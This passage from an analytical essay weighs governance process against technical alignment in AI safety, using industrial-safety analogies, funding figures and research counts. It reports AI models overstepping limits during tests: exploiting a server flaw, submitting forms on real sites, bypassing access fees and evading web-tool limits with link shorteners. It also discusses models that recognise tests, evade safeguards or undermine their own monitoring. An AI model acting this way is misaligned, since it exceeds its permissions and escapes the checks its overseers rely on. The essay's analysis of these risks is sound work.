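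Anthropic also blamed the incidents on procedure. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as naming "a failure of operational security" alongside two alignment problems: biased reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that teams reassigned to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their normal roles.

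### Cutting off the live web

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on less serious cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around fee or access-token requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

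*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This measure ranks high in the hierarchy of controls because it separates the hazard from the people it could harm.

But cutting off live access does not change the model. Suppose a company carries out 10,000 test runs a month with live access, and one run in 1,000 leads to an unintended action on a real site. Cutting off access reduces the monthly count from ten to zero. The model would still take such actions in one run in 1,000 if it had access, and customers who connect it to the web will still face that rate. Treating the lower count as evidence of better alignment would repeat the mistake of judging roof bolts by total deaths.

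The restriction may also make tests less informative. Testers cannot see how a model would behave on the real web if it has no access to it, and an obviously closed environment may be easier to recognise as a test. UK AISI is trying to limit this problem by building controls that allow some connections and block others.

### No accident rate for AI

Airlines count accidents per million flights, but nobody publishes a comparable rate of serious harm per million uses of an AI model. Any rate calculated from the available counts depends heavily on what they are divided by. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that six of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs had reached real systems, or about 4 per 100,000. It later found a seventh and widened its search to around 481 million transcripts of all kinds, finding no other cases as serious. Dividing seven by 481 million gives a rate almost 3,000 times lower,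 although the models had not become safer. Neither rate describes ordinary use, because the models in the incidents ran without their usual filters and had been told to break into something.

Developers also run many of the tests themselves and decide which results to publish and when outsiders get access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the release of Mythos 5.1 was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. UK AISI included the model in later simulations, after its public release. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of Anthropic's own incidents, which should make that part of the record easier to trust.

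OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3 is closer to a failure rate per unit of use, because it drew on conversations similar to real ones. But it mostly measured everyday failures, which may predict catastrophes as poorly as the injury rate did at Texas City.

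## Does AI governance give process too much weight?

People who say that AI governance gives process too much weight could mean any of four things:

- The rules ask for too many procedures and too few technical results.
- Governance gets too much of the money and staff, and technical research too little.
- Process gets more credit than it deserves for the safety that AI models already have.
- The next dollar would do more good in technical research than in governance.

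Each of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a company could publish a framework that contains only procedures while most of its safety staff worked on alignment.

The charge that process dominates the rules is the easiest to check. By one count, 22 of the 28 commitments in Anthropic's policy are process and none requires a change to the model. SB 53 and the EU code also favor process. That emphasis could still be right while legislators have no accepted measure of alignment to write into law. The case that process gets too much weight is stronger for safeguards, because regulators could already require them to achieve a stated result.

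### What researchers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12.5%. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Universities produced 795 of the safety papers and companies 383.

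The 12.5% includes policy research as well as technical safety work, so a new way to train models to be honest and a proposal for auditing AI companies would each count as one paper. The company papers are still some evidence against the charge that process gets too much weight, because research on alignment and testing grew quickly while policy and governance remained a low priority throughout. But a count of papers will understate companies' governance work, much of which goes into frameworks and reports.

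The count also leaves out a lot:

- Every institution outside those 11, including all Chinese developers and government bodies such as UK AISI
- System cards, and papers that appeared only on Meta's website
- Research that companies kept to themselves, which may be growing as they compete more closely
- Everything since March 2025

The sorting was rough too. A keyword search cut the collection by about half. A language model then rejected around two-thirds of what remained and put each of the others in exactly one of eight categories. It put several papers on flattery and persuasion by chatbots under alignment and other headings, although they also concern how products affect their users.

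Strauss and colleagues complain instead that companies study models in the laboratory and neglect what happens after release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering. Filters have some of the clearest measured effects of any AI safety measure, so safeguards may be more neglected than alignment in published research.

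### Staff and money

The charge has some support when applied to staffing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 300 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2022, and 100 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. By 2025 there were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. The technical share fell from 75% to 55%, and 400 of the 700 additional staff (57%) were non-technical.

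Governance started from a very low level, so its fast growth does not show that it has become too large. The 55% technical share is also uncertain. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it missed dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. If these employed another 200 people, the technical share would be 62% if all of them were technical staff and 46% if none were.

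Funding has grown even faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders as of November, with best guesses for those that publish no figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Technical research, security, training, policy |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Biological and cyber defences, model safety, young people |
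| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advice to large donors, and its own AI fund |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m | Governance capacity and international cooperation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Limits on AI, technical controls, beneficial uses |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32m | About $138m | Mixed |

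Funding comes to roughly $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. These totals do not separate technical work from governance, but the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, appears to favour technical work. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The funder's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

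Governance grants can be much smaller. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. This was only one of the foundation's programmes, so comparing it with the $160 million does not show how funding is balanced across the field.

How much safety funding counts as technical also depends on how testing is classified. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) quotes an analysis of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had recorded for 2024. The analysis found that 68% went to evaluations and benchmarking. A critic could count testing as process, which would leave only about $9 million for alignment and all other technical work, while a supporter of the grants could count all $28 million as technical.

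These totals don't include what AI companies spend on their own safety work, or political spending, which may decide whether there are binding rules at all. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that an industry-backed political group started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 the group had gone a quarter without new donations, and groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of election money.

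According to the available figures, the field has slightly more technical staff than governance staff, its governance side is growing rapidly, and its largest funder gives heavily to technical work. This is not evidence that governance crowds out technical research.

### Credit and the next dollar

The claim that process gets too much credit is harder to test, because it has no definite meaning until the critic chooses a rule for dividing credit between process and engineering. A critic doesn't need such a rule to argue reasonably that a particular procedure achieved nothing.

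A funder mostly needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. A simple calculation shows why informed people can disagree about that. Suppose a technical method removes some fraction of the danger from each AI model that uses it, and the developers who adopt it are responsible for some fraction of the total danger. The method then reduces the total danger by the product of those two fractions.

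| | Strong method, half adopted | Weak method, widely adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Danger the method removes | 80% | 20% |
| Share of danger covered by adopters | 50% | 90% |
| Overall reduction | 40% | 18% |
| If the method removes 10 points more | 45% | 27% |
| If adoption rises by 10 points | 48% | 20% |

Better rules do slightly more good than better research when a safety method is strong but many developers ignore it, and filters against help with biological weapons probably resemble this case. Alignment of very capable models looks more like the opposite case, where nearly everyone uses a weak method, because no developer has a method known to work. In that case, better research does far more good than better rules. The two kinds of improvement may also cost very different amounts, and nobody has measured either cost for AI.

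Money may not be what limits progress in either field. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its growth, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Hiring another experienced researcher or policy expert could therefore achieve more than spending the same amount on grants.

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, makes the case for spending on institutions now. Watney argues that nobody can predict when important policy changes will become possible, so people need to work out good proposals in advance. This is an argument for starting early, because institutions take time to build, and it applies equally to alignment research, which may take years to produce a usable method.

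### The case for more engineering

The most direct support for the claim that AI governance gives process too much weight comes from workplace research. Dyreborg and colleagues found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than rules and training did. By analogy, a filter should prevent more misuse of a model than a policy that forbids it.

The analogy works less well for alignment because the employers in those studies bought safety needles and logging machines that already existed, while alignment researchers are still trying to invent an equivalent. A fair comparison would weigh the full cost of inventing safer needles, including failed designs, against the cost of training nurses. The studies did not do this, and they provide almost no evidence about catastrophes.

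Another argument is that a developer can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. Ontario's hospitals adopted the surgical checklist without a measurable fall in deaths, and the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft missed the danger that destroyed it. But technical work can fail similarly if a team trains a model to score well on tests without making it safer. Some procedures also have measured benefits, such as the random inspections that cut injuries in California. The failures are a good reason to have procedures that check results.

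The most serious argument is that management cannot solve a technical problem. If developers don't know how to give a very capable model safe aims, an audit can only record that they don't know. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made this point in a reply to an essay by Stephen Casper on the forum LessWrong. Byrnes argues that without a technical solution, more and more people will learn how to build powerful systems that do not care whether humans survive, and building them will be very profitable. Rules would have to keep people from doing so indefinitely, despite the profit.

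Management can still reduce the harm from a problem it cannot solve. Engineers made boilers safer before they fully understood why boilers failed. A developer that decides not to build a dangerous system has removed the hazard, which is the best option in the hierarchy of controls. Byrnes accepts that people could in principle never build such systems, but doubts that they could hold off forever. On this view, process can provide time, which is most useful if researchers use it to find a solution.

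### The case for process

Process can lead companies to find hazards and pay to fix them, as Chaney argued about the steel mills. OpenAI's costly new monitoring for its most capable models may be an AI example, although it is hard to tell how much the framework led to the decision to require it and how much the Hugging Face breach did.

Procedures also tend to find only what their designers thought to look for, as with Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 before its release. Even when a procedure finds a hazard, someone needs a way to fix it. The 1969 mining law could work quickly partly because roof bolts already existed and companies only had to install more. An auditor who finds that a model has dangerous aims may have no equally reliable remedy to demand, except keeping the model out of use.

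Supporters of process also point out that research protects no one until developers use it, just as seat belts didn't protect drivers who left them unfastened. Adoption is even less certain among companies that build products on a developer's model. Strauss and colleagues note that these products may lack the protections in the developer's own app, and that little or no research has been published on how many companies add their own.

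However, useful safety methods sometimes spread without any rule requiring them. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. Companies are less likely to adopt a measure voluntarily if it is expensive or turns customers away, as Anthropic's early filters did when they blocked harmless requests.

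Another argument is that commercial pressure is itself a hazard. A company has less reason to study a harm if publishing the result could hurt sales or lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause partly because it feared that less careful competitors would take the lead. Funding for outside safety work also depends partly on how well the AI industry does. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two of the largest individual donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied to AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

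If commercial pressure is the hazard, though, more company-run procedures are a weak remedy, because the same managers will write, interpret and decide when to relax them. The argument mainly supports laws, outside inspectors and independent funding. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving tries to keep its funding independent by donating its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

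Pressure is also a reason to use engineering where possible. A manager facing a tight deadline can postpone a review more easily than remove a protection built into the model. The profit motive can also favour safety, as Hausman suggested for nuclear reactors, but an AI company has the same incentive only if unsafe models cost it money. That depends on regulators, courts and customers.

### Critics who find the frameworks too technical

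An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes almost the opposite complaint, that AI risk management concentrates too narrowly on models and on technical tools such as capability tests, filters and limits on access. The essay argues that harm comes from the way a model interacts with people, organisations and public services, so making one component safer may not reduce it.

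They give the example of New Orleans. After Hurricane Katrina, the government built a $14.5 billion flood control system because people saw the broken levee as the hazard. But the nearly 1,400 deaths came from a combination of the hurricane, the levee failure, weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure. The example can also support the case for engineering. A levee that held would have kept out much of the water whatever the state of public services, so either a sound levee or better services might have saved many of the same people.

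The Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects more specifically to safety cases that argue a model is not capable of causing harm. These start with a dangerous ability and then work out how it could hurt someone. The essay argues that developers should start with the harm and work backwards through everything that contributes to it. In long conversations with chatbots, for example, a model's safety training can wear down, so a test that uses short exchanges could miss the danger. Carmakers already have to allow for "ordinary abuse", meaning predictable misuse of a car, even when the contract forbids it.

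Working backwards is easiest for harms that have already happened, such as the AI-generated sexual images that the essay examines. For a catastrophe without precedent, investigators have no victims or records to start from, so they must imagine the route to harm whether they work forwards or backwards.

The frameworks can be both too procedural and too technical, because the two complaints are about different things. For example, a rule to test a model's knowledge of biology every six months is a procedure for examining a piece of technology. Someone worried about excessive process would put more effort into changing the model. The remedy in the Knight First Amendment Institute paper would be to involve more people from outside the company, such as experts on the harm in question. The paper argues that companies lack independence, represent few interests but their own, and have routines that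 can filter out the information about risk that regulators want.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

System safety, an approach Leveson helped develop, includes a more general version of this criticism. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, beginning with the principle that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Suppose engineers remove every measurable bias from a program that predicts crime. Police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily can still make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the program's next version.

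Dobbe sets out four things that anyone controlling a system needs:

- A goal that includes the safety limits
- A way to act on the system
- A way to observe what it is doing
- An accurate idea of how it behaves

The UK test of July 2026 lacked a clear safety limit and live monitoring. Better procedures could have provided both without any advance in alignment.

The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Safety Category Error* (2026) summarises a similar view from Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at the Harvard centre, who treats AI as one component of a system. He advises, "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." This is sensible for many uses. A bank can let an unreliable model draft letters if an employee reads each one before it goes out.

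System safety works less well when the component can change the rest of the system. Engineers can put an unreliable pump in a safe plant because the pump will not bypass the valves, but a capable model with access to the company's software might find a way around its safeguards. System safety does not necessarily favour process over engineering, since Dobbe includes physical design among the ways to enforce a safety limit. Its main objection is to judging a model in isolation, which both technical researchers and people who write safety frameworks can do.

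### Would solving alignment be enough?

Casper goes further, arguing that the AI safety community should see safety as a permanent institutional problem. He says solving alignment would be enough only if the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no catastrophe came from the combined effects of many systems. He would prioritize government capacity, transparency, accountability, and disaster preparation.

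Casper mainly compares AI with nuclear technology. The technical problem of nuclear technology is almost solved, since power plants rarely fail catastrophically and bombs work as their owners intend. The world is still in danger from nuclear war for institutional reasons, so technical control is not sufficient for safety. But institutions are the main remaining nuclear problem partly because engineers solved so much of the technical one, which AI developers have not yet done.

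Casper also thinks it very unlikely that an AI catastrophe would come from people who were following the best safety practices of their time. If so, getting more developers to follow those practices would be valuable, but the practices themselves would be no less important. If most people killed in car crashes had not worn seat belts, that would be evidence that seat belts save lives, as well as evidence for laws requiring them.

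Byrnes replied that alignment researchers generally don't believe a technical solution would be enough, and compared their work to building high-security laboratories for dangerous viruses. Such laboratories are worth building even though some scientists still study potential pandemic viruses with weaker precautions. Byrnes wants some people to make the safer technology cheap and easy to use, others to get laboratories to adopt it, and others to argue against doing the riskiest research at all.

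Casper agreed that alignment solutions should exist, but still disagrees with Byrnes about how much more alignment the world needs. Casper thinks it more likely than not that developers are already good enough at alignment, and warns that further progress could speed up AI development and make misuse more dangerous. Byrnes expects future systems to be much harder to align than current ones. The behaviour of Mythos 5 in the UK test is hard to reconcile with the view that existing methods are good enough.

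Another commenter questioned whether the institutional problem is permanent. On this view, AI much more capable than people would solve many coordination problems, so the critical period may last a few decades at most. That would make the technical work before then more urgent, but the argument holds only if the new systems are aligned with human interests. If they are not, having them manage our institutions would make the problem worse.

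### How AI differs from older industries

All these arguments draw to some extent on industries that differ from AI in important ways, and the differences do not all favour the same side.

CAST and Mark could work from detailed reports on many fatal accidents, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. This weakens the case for copying accident investigation and strengthens the case for procedures that look for problems before a serious accident, such as hazard analysis and near-miss reporting. The lack of a record also makes engineering harder, because many of the most successful workplace safety devices targeted one well-known cause of injury. Developers can compensate with protections that work against several dangers at once, as Trevithick did with boilers.

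An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, so a single improvement can save lives for a long time. Developers replace AI models much sooner, which counts against laws that name a particular device and repairs that help only one model. It favours standing procedures, which apply to whatever model comes next, and technical methods that carry over between models. Anthropic, for example, transferred the idea behind its filters to newer models while using much less computing power.

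**Weaker theory and measurement.** An alignment test gives weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than a pressure test gave for a boiler, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently. This is a strong reason to spend more on technical research, including on better tests. Better tests would also improve governance, since a rule that delays a release after a bad result works only if the test detects the problem.

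AI models face people who deliberately try to get around their safeguards, which factory machines rarely do. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts to get dangerous information from a model. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000). If the company notices the pattern and closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2%. The filter is engineering and the decision to close the account is usually process, so the best protection combines them.

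Misuse also limits what alignment can achieve. A model that perfectly serves its operator will serve a malicious operator too. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps, but only while the developer controls the training and can prevent the model from being stolen. The risk of misuse is therefore mainly a reason for safeguards, security and rules about access.

**AI systems may act against their operators.** This difference from industrial machinery is the strongest argument for alignment research. A misaligned model might look for gaps in its safeguards. It could interfere with the procedures meant to control it, especially if the company relies on AI for its safety work. Anthropic plans to use AI to search the logs of its critical development work for threats, so a misaligned model could end up helping to check itself.

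The same possibility increases the value of controls that do not depend on the model's cooperation, such as cutting off internet access or requiring a person to approve important actions. A developer can use these before anyone has solved alignment, but each makes the model slower or less useful, and competitors may do without them.
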